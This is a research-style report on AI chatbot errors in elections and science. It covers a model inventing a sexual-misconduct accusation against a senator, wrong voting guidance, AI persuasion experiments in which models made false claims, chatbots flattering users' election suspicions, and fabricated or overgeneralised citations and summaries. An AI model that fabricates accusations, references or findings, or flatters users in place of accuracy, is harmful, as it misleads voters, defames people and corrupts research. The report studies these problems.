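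Amazon objected that Alexa is designed to use established sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia, not AI-generated databases. It said it had found the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's voter guides. Google said its systems automatically check claims against trusted data. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their partnerships with Democracy Works, which Schaul and Duncan say did not prevent significant errors. That is a fair description of what voters saw, but a weak test of the official data. The newspaper published its results only four days after OpenAI announced that the data was in ChatGPT, so some or all of the guides may predate the announcement.

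### Marsha Blackburn and Gemma

Google's model Gemma invented a scandal about Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who was then running for governor. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma answered that during a 1987 campaign for the state senate, a state trooper had alleged that she pressured him to get prescription drugs for her and that their relationship involved non-consensual acts. Blackburn complained about the answer in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 30 October 2025.

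Blackburn wrote that there had never been such an accusation or person, and that her campaign was in 1998. Gemma's links to supposed news articles led to error pages and unrelated stories. Blackburn called the answer defamation rather than a harmless hallucination. She also saw it as part of a pattern of bias against conservatives, and cited the activist Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google over similar accusations.

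Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try out its models. Google said it had intended Gemma for developers and researchers, never for consumers or for factual questions. Developers could still use it through the API.

Google's explanation is reasonable, though limited. Gemma is a family of relatively small models that developers can download and adapt, for example to sort documents or summarise text they supply. A small model stores fewer facts, and without web search it has no source to check a name against. An error rate measured on Gemma would be a poor estimate of the rate for Gemini, Google's consumer chatbot.

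But the model answered the question in detail and with links, and people who were not developers could use AI Studio. A developer can also build Gemma into a public product whose users never learn which model wrote the answer. Closing one website does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

No voter is known to have believed the accusation. Blackburn's letter, which called it false, must have brought it to far more people than Gemma did. The case is good evidence that a model can invent a sexual crime by a candidate during a campaign, but it provides no evidence that the invention cost her support.

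### Too little time and too few readers

A candidate whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime has less time to get the claim corrected than other people do, because a correction after polling day may restore the candidate's reputation but cannot change the result. The two publishers who took Google to court in Munich wrote to the company in early February 2026 and got their injunction in May. That is fast for a court, but it is longer than most British election campaigns.

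Chatbots can start giving correct answers soon after a fact check is published. The fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots on false claims circulating online, including a fake picture involving the airline Ryanair and a miscaptioned Green Party video. After it published fact checks on those two, every model that had made errors about them gave corrected answers. OpenAI objected that the charity had tested through the API.

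Fact-checkers could find those falsehoods because they were public. Robinson points out that a false answer in a private chat may reach only one voter. The answer may also differ from one conversation to the next, which leaves no single claim to rebut. A public denial can also backfire. When Jonathan Turley denied an accusation, Bing cited his denial as proof of it.

Minor candidates are the most exposed to these errors. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters* notes that models usually have less data on local contenders, whose races get less press coverage and whose platforms may be less detailed. As a result, models leave candidates out and make things up. States United, for example, found most of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor incomplete. A party leader has a press office and hundreds of articles that contradict a false claim, while a first-time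 council candidate may have a single web page. A voter who finds nothing else about that candidate has no reason to trust the page over the chatbot.

### Whether the errors favour one side

Errors that affect all parties equally still misinform voters, but they are less likely to change who wins. Some evidence suggests that chatbots mention some parties and politicians more than others. Tech Policy Press reports that a Dutch public authority found chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones before the municipal elections of March 2026. Robinson cites an analysis by the company Peec AI of answers to 5,000 neutral prompts about British politics. Reform UK appeared in 88% of the AI overviews, and its leader, Nigel Farage, was mentioned more often than Keir Starmer, then the prime minister.

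An answer can mention a party in order to criticise it, so a mention does not necessarily indicate favour. Reform UK was also prominent in the news, and the 88% is hard to interpret without the figures for the other parties. The Dutch result is easier to interpret because it concerns recommendations, but it suggests a bias towards well-known parties rather than towards the left or right.

This evidence does not show whether chatbots invent more scandals about one political side. Blackburn and Starbuck are both conservatives, but two complaints cannot establish a pattern, and people who already suspect technology companies of bias may be more likely to look for such errors and publicise them. A proper test would ask the same model the same question about scandals for hundreds of candidates, matched by office and prominence, and count the false accusations by party. The Demos test found only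 one invented scandal of each kind, which is far too few for this comparison.

A model could also harm one side in an election without being biased. If it invented scandals at random, some close contests would by chance have a false accusation against only one candidate.

### Proposals for new duties in Britain

Ball (2026) reports in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that the UK's Electoral Commission is developing an AI system that would warn candidates about significant deepfakes soon after they appear on social media. Vijay Rangarajan, the commission's chief executive, gave the example of a fake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election in which the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw.

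A three-hour warning would solve much of the timing problem for public fakes, but it would not help with a scandal that a chatbot invents in a private chat, because there is no post to find. The nearest equivalent for chatbots would be to ask them regularly about every candidate during a campaign and report any false answers to the candidate and the chatbot's company.

The law has a similar gap. The Online Safety Act requires social media and search services to deal with certain kinds of harmful content, but it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot is, or is part of, a type of service that the act regulates, as Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains. A chatbot's false claim may be outside the rules while it stays in the chat, but if a user posts it on social media, the rules treat it like any other post. Demos wants the government to close this gap. It argues that the errors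 could have severe implications for democracy, since a fifth of the adults in its poll had used AI to find information about the May elections.

Full Fact has proposed making false statements about candidates a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, which would require regulated services to assess the risk of such statements and take proportionate steps to keep them from users. The charity also wants a new duty on the largest platforms and search engines to address risks to elections. Under the Representation of the People Act 1983, the offence applies to someone who makes a false statement about a candidate's character or conduct in order to affect the result. This fits chatbots badly, because OpenAI and Google don't intend to affect an election when their chatbots invent an expenses scandal. The broader duty would be more useful against accidental errors because it need not depend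 on intent.

The Representation of the People Bill, which was before the House of Lords in late 2026, gives Parliament an opportunity to act. But Full Fact told MPs that key amendments on online safety had failed because they fell outside the bill's scope.

In a Lords debate on 30 November, ministers rejected a ban on political deepfakes because, they argued, there is no reliable way to tell whether AI made a given video or recording, according to Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*. This is a serious problem for a video of unknown origin, but a chatbot's owner knows that AI wrote its answers. It is harder to establish whether those answers are false. Official records can show who is standing, but during a campaign neither a regulator nor a company is well placed to decide whether a vague accusation of nepotism is fair.

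Electoral law is also already complicated. Picton and Hawley report in *Loose ends* (2026) that the government had tabled almost 300 amendments to the bill, and that Rangarajan called the time to train parties and candidates in the new rules "tight". The commission wants Parliament to consolidate the existing law. More duties would add to that burden, although these would fall mainly on technology companies rather than party volunteers.

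A better argument for caution is that voters could lose useful information. A company that faces fines for false statements about candidates may stop answering questions about them, as Google did when it replaced its search engine's election summaries with links. BBC Wales found serious errors, but CARE reports that the chatbots also gave helpful insights into the parties in many cases. If chatbots refused all questions about candidates, minor candidates could lose the most, because voters have few other places to read about them.

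A duty limited to checkable facts would avoid much of this problem. British election officials publish the names of all the candidates in each constituency once nominations close, so a company could check every name in an answer against that list before showing the answer. This would catch invented candidates and dead people named as candidates. For accusations of misconduct, the model could be required to cite a source that reports the accusation or leave it out. Gemma's story about Blackburn would have failed that check, because none of its links led to an article about the accusation.

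## Whether chatbot errors change votes

A wrong deadline or an invented scandal affects an election only if people who see it vote differently or fail to vote. Surveys give a rough idea of how many voters ask chatbots about elections, but there is far less evidence on what those voters then do.

### How many voters ask a chatbot

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults, conducted between 12 and 18 October 2026, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). Other surveys produced much higher figures. In May the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates, and 15% chose chatbots (Caucus AI, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). In Opinium's British poll for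 Demos, 20% had used AI to find information about the May elections. The National Conference on Citizenship, an American nonprofit, put the share using AI for election information at two in five.

Some of the gap comes from the questions. Change Research asked about plans, which people don't always carry out, and it asked registered voters, who probably follow elections more closely than adults in general. Timing may matter too. The British survey ran from 30 April to 6 May, the last week before polling day, according to Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation*. Pew finished more than two weeks before the midterms, and some Americans may have turned to a chatbot only after that.

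The surveys also reached people in different ways. Pew recruits its panel at random and interviews some members by telephone. Change Research found respondents through online advertisements and text messages, which may over-represent people comfortable with new technology. Pew's method has a weakness too, since only 3% of the people it originally tried to recruit answered.

AI overviews are probably the largest source of confusion. Pew asked about chatbots, but people asked whether they have used "AI" may also count overviews. In the Change Research poll, 62% expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. If half of them saw an overview, 31% of voters would get a machine-written answer from search, about twice the share who planned to ask a chatbot. The true share is unknown, and Google replaced many of its election summaries with links in 2026. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre,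 found that daily use of chatbots rose from 6% to 11% of American adults between 2024 and 2026, while use of AI search results rose from 7% to 15%.

Pew's 8% is the best available estimate of how many Americans deliberately asked a chatbot about the midterms, but it is too low an estimate of how many read an AI answer about them.

*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of these users looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked something they had heard or read. Only 40% asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail, and the same share wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. These percentages come from 427 people, so each could be off by about six points.

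Records of real conversations also suggest that voters mostly want facts. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an analysis by the political scientist Jonathan Nagler of questions people asked Grok and ChatGPT. Between 5% and 18% of the questions were political, depending on the dataset, and people asked for facts much more often than for judgements such as whom to vote for.

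### An estimate for 100,000 voters

Suppose 8% of a district's 100,000 voters each ask a chatbot one question about how to vote. In the nonprofit IFPG's October audit, 5.9% of answers on voting logistics contained errors that could seriously mislead a voter. At that rate, about 470 of those 8,000 voters would get such an answer. If one in ten of them acted on it, that would be about 47 people, or 236 if half did.

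But only 40% of the people in Pew's survey who used chatbots for election information asked about voting procedure. Counting only them cuts every figure by more than half.

| Voters who ask about procedure | Get a misleading answer | Act on it, if 10% do | Act on it, if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (all who ask about the election) | 472 | 47 | 236 |
| 3,200 (40% of them) | 189 | 19 | 94 |

Nobody has measured the share of voters who act on a misleading answer. Experiments on trust suggest that many people accept what a chatbot tells them, but a voter may also get a reminder from a party, a relative or the election office before the mistake matters. Acting on a wrong answer doesn't always stop someone from voting either. A voter given the wrong date will miss the election if they turn up a day late, but can come back if they turn up a day early.

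Other assumptions could raise the estimate. If each of the 3,200 voters asked five questions, and each answer had an independent 5.9% chance of being misleading, about 840 of them would get at least one misleading answer. The estimate also leaves out AI overviews.

The error rate might be lower than IFPG found. Bode and Groome report on an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, in which most answers about who can vote, and when, where and how, were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time. That leaves an error rate of about 5 to 8%, which includes some errors that would do no harm. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

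Even 94 lost votes would rarely change who wins. If those votes would have split 60–40 between two candidates, losing them would change the margin by 19 votes. If all 94 would have gone to the same candidate, the margin would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The losses could hurt one candidate more, because 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults, and age groups often vote differently. Losses of this size could decide a very close contest, but those 94 people would have lost their votes whatever the result.

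The estimate also ignores voters whom a chatbot helps. About 3,000 of the 3,200 people would get an answer that didn't mislead them. If 3% of them voted only because a chatbot had explained how, they would make up for the 94 lost votes. That share is unknown too, so chatbots could be raising or lowering turnout.

### Experiments on persuasion

False claims about candidates could also change votes by changing whom people prefer. Two studies published in December 2025 tested how well language models persuade people when instructed to. They checked the models' claims for accuracy but did not test accidental errors in ordinary chatbot answers.

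*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025, *Nature*) reports experiments in which people talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. About 2,300 Americans took part ahead of the 2024 presidential election and rated the candidates before and after the conversation. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved by about 10 points.

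The models persuaded people mainly by giving factual claims and evidence, and they were less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using these. Some of the claims were untrue, and in all three countries the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

In a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person had a smaller effect.

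The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When GPT-4o was instructed to fill its replies with facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Instructing a model to use false information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the extra errors look more like a side effect of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds. A campaign that wanted only a persuasive chatbot could therefore spread false claims unintentionally.

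A shift of this kind in an experiment is likely to change the votes only of people who are close to undecided. Someone who rates Harris at 20 out of 100 and moves to 24 will still vote for Trump. The participants had also agreed to talk to a model that argued for one side, and few voters seek out such a conversation. According to Pew, about 3% of American adults asked a chatbot how to choose a candidate, and an ordinary chatbot is not instructed to favour either candidate.

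Voters also hear from the other side before they vote. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the shift remained after a month, which is surprisingly durable, though most of it had faded. The results from Canada and Poland are harder to discount, because 10 points is a large effect and people's stated voting intentions also changed, although the researchers did not observe how anybody voted.

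### Chatbots that reject false claims

In Pew's survey, more people used chatbots to check claims than to ask about voting procedure. Chatbots seem to check old claims fairly well. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, tested six chatbots on well-known myths about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and voting by noncitizens. The researchers took the claims from the profiles and social media feeds of people who deny election results (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

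The researchers posed as users sympathetic to these theories and kept pressing when a chatbot disagreed. All six chatbots disputed every theory. They often praised the user's patriotism or sympathised with the suspicion, then gave facts that contradicted it. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, says in an interview in Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that he had feared the chatbots would end up agreeing with the user. Models also rejected most misleading claims in the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues.

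The details were much less reliable. Half of the responses in the Brennan Center's tests contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. A third had a factual error and a third had broken links or misleading citations, so about one in six had both. When asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, Claude correctly explained why this was implausible, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

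An error like that doesn't change the conclusion, but a suspicious reader who notices it may reject the whole answer. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down, so those pages may once have supported the chatbot's claims.

These results look inconsistent with NewsGuard's tests, in which chatbots returned false claims 35% of the time in August 2025. But the Brennan Center tested systems that were a year newer, and it used myths that were older and better documented than many of NewsGuard's claims. Norden expects chatbots to cope with new conspiracy theories because these usually repeat familiar themes, such as ballots appearing after the polls close. His reasoning is plausible for claims about voter fraud in general, but less so for a new rumour about one candidate.

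The Brennan Center tested what chatbots wrote, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. A group led by researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) has better evidence on this. They study "prebunking", which means warning people about a false claim before they encounter it. In August 2024 they ran an experiment with 4,293 registered voters, some of whom read warnings written with the help of a language model. The warnings reduced belief in specific election rumours for at least a week. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) extends this work by testing both AI-written articles and chatbot conversations.

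The Caltech experiment is good evidence that text from a language model can correct beliefs about elections. But the experiment used text prepared for that purpose, whereas an ordinary user gets a correction only if they think to ask and the chatbot answers correctly.

### Whether the fears are overblown

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that fears about the effect of generative AI on misinformation are overblown. They doubt that more false content would matter much, because there is already far more of it than people read, and demand limits its spread more than supply does. They also doubt that more convincing content would make much difference, because people who spread falsehoods could already make good fakes and often do well with crude ones. Even if AI tailored falsehoods to each reader, they argue, a campaign would still have to reach those readers,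 and there is little evidence that tailored messages work much better than ordinary ones.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay concluded that the predicted outsized effects on the 2024 elections had not happened and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. The 2026 survey figures support part of their case, because most people still did not ask chatbots about the election.

Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, accept that AI caused no widespread catastrophe in 2024 but warn against mistaking that for stability. AP-NORC's figures lend their warning some support, since daily chatbot use nearly doubled over the next two years. The persuasion experiments also weaken the claim that AI cannot change many minds, though they support the view that tailoring messages adds little.

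Another reply is that researchers lack the data to detect an effect. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections, we're still working* describes a search for AI in political advertisements on Meta and Google. The companies' exported data did not include the labels that mark AI content, so the team had to search the advertisements by hand, and its archive ended up with 71 examples of AI use. Private conversations with chatbots are even harder to study because there is no public archive of them. The missing data is a good reason not to treat a lack of known cases as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence of large effects.

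Caucus AI argues that even the 15% of voters who planned to use chatbots could decide a close election. But far fewer than 15% would get a false answer and change their vote because of it. Voters who had not decided which party to support for Congress were also less likely to plan on using a chatbot (9%) than those backing the Democrats (15%) or the Republicans (17%).

Simon, Altay and Mercier were mostly concerned with falsehoods that someone produces and spreads. Their argument applies fairly well to an invented scandal, which a committed supporter is likely to dismiss, but less well to a wrong registration deadline. A voter who asks for the date usually has no opinion to defend and wants to act on the answer, so it helps little that people's minds are hard to change. The introduction to *Don't Panic (Yet)* lists the growing use of chatbots for search as a concern because it could affect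 how well informed people are about politics.

### Evidence since the midterms

As of early December 2026, no chatbot error is known to have prevented anyone from voting in the midterms or to have changed a result. The analyses published in the first month after the election mostly address other questions. Bode and Groome summarise research that experts discussed days before the vote, and Kohler (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, examines how American states use and regulate AI in elections.

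Such cases may have gone unnoticed. Someone who missed the deadline may not remember where they got the date, and election offices generally record why they rejected a registration or ballot, not what the voter had read. Researchers could survey people whose registrations arrived late or whose ballots officials rejected, and ask what information they had relied on. Comparing them with people who voted successfully would show whether those who used chatbots were more likely to fail, though the two groups could also differ in age and voting experience.

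## Invented references and misreported findings in science

Scientists publish their reference lists, so anyone can check whether the works on them exist. In May 2026 two research teams reported checking the references in millions of papers. One estimated that by August 2025 about 0.27% of the references in new papers in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical research, were invented. The other found a rate of about 0.004% in the same archive over three years. The two rates differ mostly because the teams used different methods, and the higher one is probably closer to the true rate.

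### How an invented reference gets into a paper

When asked for sources, a chatbot without web search writes each reference as it writes any other text, by choosing likely words. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine one reference invented this way. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* on single-session interventions for mental health. The article does not exist, but the first author does study such interventions and has published with the other two, and the volume and page numbers are plausible. The DOI, a code that identifies a publication online, begins like the journal's real ones but leads nowhere.

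Naddaf and Quill also describe an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews with 176 references. Nearly 20% of the references were fabricated, and 45% of the rest had errors, often in the DOI. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid references, while those written under looser instructions more often made unsupported claims.

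A chatbot can insert an invented reference even when an author hasn't asked it for sources. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher who led one of the two audits, says he used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked its references. A journal editor then questioned one that the chatbot had added. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary in the journal *PNAS* whose authors gave Microsoft's Copilot a list of PubMed numbers to turn into formatted references. Each number identifies one real paper, so an ordinary database lookup would have found the correct details. Most of the references Copilot returned could not be traced.

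Researchers and reviewers often don't check references. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 97 researchers, and 76.7% of the reviewers among them said they did not thoroughly check references. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports from the same survey that 41.5% of researchers pasted in ready-formatted references without checking them. The sample is small, but reviewers assessing an experiment have little reason to look up fifty references.

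Detecting an invented reference can depend on luck, such as whether it names a real author who can be alerted. Google Scholar automatically notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, that the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints (papers posted online before peer review), but the reference named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to his work.

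Software can search more systematically. It extracts each reference from the paper, separates the title from the authors and the DOI, and looks for a match in publication databases. If it finds none, a person can open the DOI, search the web and look through the cited journal's archive.

### An estimate from untraceable titles

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from PubMed Central and three preprint archives: arXiv for physics, mathematics and computing, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for social science, law and the humanities.

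Their program looked up each title in two large databases and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and fixed titles that the software had extracted badly, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. The team searched Google Scholar for the rest.

Many of the remaining unmatched titles were probably real, because databases miss some obscure journals and software garbles some text. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that earlier level as ordinary error. They counted only the excess as invented, without trying to sort individual titles into real and invented. For example, if 0.5% of titles were unmatched before chatbots and 0.8% are now, the estimated share of invented references is 0.3%.

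| Archive | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to December, the four archives took in 146,932 invented references in 2025.

The method assumes that ordinary errors did not become more common after 2022, though some may have, for example if researchers began citing more material that databases do not cover. But the excess was larger in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, and in the arXiv subfields where such writing was most common (a correlation of 0.44). Any other cause would also have to explain both patterns and the timing of the increase.

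The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz's team attributes a similar delay in its data to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. Publication time cannot explain the delay on arXiv, where authors post papers without waiting for a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay may have occurred because AI research assistants, which assemble citations automatically, arrived later.

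Most of the affected papers have few untraceable references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were untraceable rose by 0.1 points. A few authors with wholly fake bibliographies therefore cannot account for the increase.

Inexperienced authors and small teams were more likely to cite works that do not exist. Last authors on arXiv papers with such citations had 62% fewer publications up to 2022 than those on similar papers. The difference was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. By 2025 these authors had largely caught up in the number of papers they published. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that AI helps careless or inexperienced researchers write more, though early-career researchers usually publish more each year anyway.

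### An audit of individual references

Topaz's team published its audit as a letter in *The Lancet*. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team examined 2.5 million open-access papers that appeared in PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. The papers contained 126 million references, and the program could check 97.1 million of them using their DOIs or PubMed numbers.

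The program compared the title in each reference with the title listed under the reference's number. If they differed, it searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classed the reference as a real work with the wrong number if any of them had the title, and as fabricated if none did. This method would probably have caught the five references that ChatGPT gave Alkaissi and McFarlane in 2023, because the references' numbers belonged to unrelated papers.

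The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 for papers published between 1 January and 18 February 2026. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references.

About nine in ten of the program's flags were correct. According to Practical Neurology, the team did not measure how many invented references the program missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, also wanted more detail about the AI system behind the audit (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

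### Why the estimates differ 65-fold

Dividing 4,046 by 97.1 million gives 0.004%, or one reference in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues estimate one in 370 for PubMed Central, a rate about 65 times as high.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz's team |
|---|---|---|
| Period behind the figure | August 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| References checked | All that appear to be academic | Those with a usable DOI or PubMed number |
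| What counts as invented | The rise in untraceable titles since 2022 | A number that belongs to another work and a title found nowhere |
| Identifies individual references | No | Yes |
| Result for PubMed Central | 0.27% | 0.004% |

The difference in time periods accounts for about a factor of three in the gap. Topaz's average includes 2023, when invented references were rare. By the end of 2025, his team was finding 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references, which still leaves a gap of about 20-fold.

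The references that Topaz's team left out could explain most of the rest. Models often invent a DOI that leads nowhere or give none at all, and the audit covered neither case. The team excluded about 23% of all references because they had no usable identifier. If about 1.1% of those were invented, the overall rate would reach 0.27%. That is plausible, but nobody has checked a sample by hand.

The two teams also treated altered titles differently. Topaz's team filtered out discrepancies such as informally shortened titles. Zhao and colleagues allowed for small differences in spelling and format, but they could have counted a real title as untraceable if a chatbot had thoroughly reworded it. Some of the excess they found may therefore be badly distorted references to real papers.

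Naddaf and Quill report a separate analysis by *Nature* and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. The software scored more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, and journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist and that the software had flagged 22 by mistake. The other 13 were unclear.

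That is 1.6% of the publications, about seven times the rate that Topaz's team found for 2025. If the same rate held across roughly 7 million scholarly publications, more than 110,000 would have an invalid reference. This estimate counts publications, so it is not comparable with Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 146,932 references. It could be too low, because the journalists did not check a few hundred other publications that the software gave some risk score. The rate also comes from five large publishers, which have more resources for screening than small ones.

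*Nature*'s result supports the view that the *Lancet* audit missed many invented references. Topaz's count is best read as a minimum, but publishers can act on it because it identifies particular papers.

### Conferences on AI and computing

Researchers who work on language models also cite invented references. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, at least three reviewers assess each submitted paper. The company GPTZero checked 4,841 of the papers accepted in 2025 and found at least 100 invented references across 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

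In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained an invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference. Naddaf and Quill put the share of papers with invented references at about 0.3% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. In 2026, a final check at ACL, one of the three conferences, found references to non-existent works in more than 100 papers that reviewers had accepted.

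In research on computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 such references in 14 papers. The number at the field's main conference, SIGCSE, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One of the 30 gave the title of a real paper but named only people who had not written it. Both large audits would probably have missed it, because they counted a reference as real if they could find its title.

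These figures describe work written with the models of 2024 and 2025, and newer models do much better. In a 2023 study, 55% of the references that ChatGPT produced with GPT-3.5 were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026). These models rarely fabricated references, though some still did. The number of new fake references may therefore fall as authors switch to better models. But the *Lancet* audit found no fall up to February 2026, and better models do not remove the fake references that journals have already published.

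### Real papers that do not support the claim

Neither audit can detect a real paper cited for a claim it does not contain, because the title, authors and DOI are all correct. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that wholly invented AI citations are a smaller problem than inaccurate, biased or incomplete ones, which researchers are far from being able to detect.

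He may be right, but such errors existed before chatbots. Topaz's team cites systematic reviews that found some kind of error in about one in four references in medical journals. Any estimate of the harm from AI would therefore need a baseline from before 2023, like the one Zhao and colleagues had for missing titles.

Researchers have better evidence on a related error, in which a summary makes a finding sound broader than it was. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes:

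- The summary drops a limit on who the result applies to, so that a finding about a particular group of patients becomes one about patients in general.
- It turns the past tense into the present, so that "the drug reduced pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain".
- It turns a result into advice, so that a therapy that helped people in a trial becomes one that doctors should recommend.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. Instructing the model to avoid inaccuracies raised the number to 80. Across all the tests of abstracts, that instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. For ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3, the excess over the originals ranged from 26% to 73% of summaries. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals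 in this respect.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles.

This strict measure counts a change of tense as much as an unsupported recommendation, although the recommendation is far more likely to affect a patient. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were true, and some may have been. The newest models they tested date from March 2025. Queen and Zou found that 44% of 50 published findings about language models had largely disappeared in newer models, so the rates for current models could be very different.

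An overgeneralised summary could do more harm than an invented reference. If a heart failure drug was tested only on patients under 65, but a summary says it helps patients with heart failure, a doctor who reads the summary may prescribe it to an 80-year-old. Peters and Chin-Yee raise this kind of risk but did not follow any doctors or patients.

### Reviews and clinical guidelines

Doctors rely on review articles, which summarise many studies of a treatment, and on guidelines that draw on those reviews. Topaz's team found 16.7 invented references per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 papers of other types.

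Review articles also have longer reference lists, Topaz said, so each reference in a review may be no more likely to be invented than one in another article. The higher rate per article still matters to readers, since they use the whole article. In the worst case his team describes, a paper on a surgical technique for diverting urine, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated.

Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that other papers already cite some of the invented works and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. Neither Columbia Nursing nor CIDRAP identifies a guideline that contained wrong advice or a patient who was harmed as a result.

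A careful systematic review is partly protected against invented references, because reviewers are supposed to obtain each study and copy out its results. The risk is greater in a narrative review, where a writer may support a claim about a treatment with a reference that nobody has opened. The risk also grows if reviewers let a language model extract the results, because the model could invent those too.

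### Credit, time and indexes

An invented reference can give real people credit for work they never did. Zhao and colleagues linked the names in arXiv references to researchers' publication records. Names in invented references were 22% less likely to match a researcher. The researchers who did match had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references, and were more likely to have male names.

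Each person probably receives few citations from this source. Zhao and colleagues expect a larger effect from the real references that chatbots suggest. In papers with untraceable references, the real references also favoured prominent researchers. But chatbots may not be the cause, because the people who wrote these papers may know fewer of the less prominent researchers.

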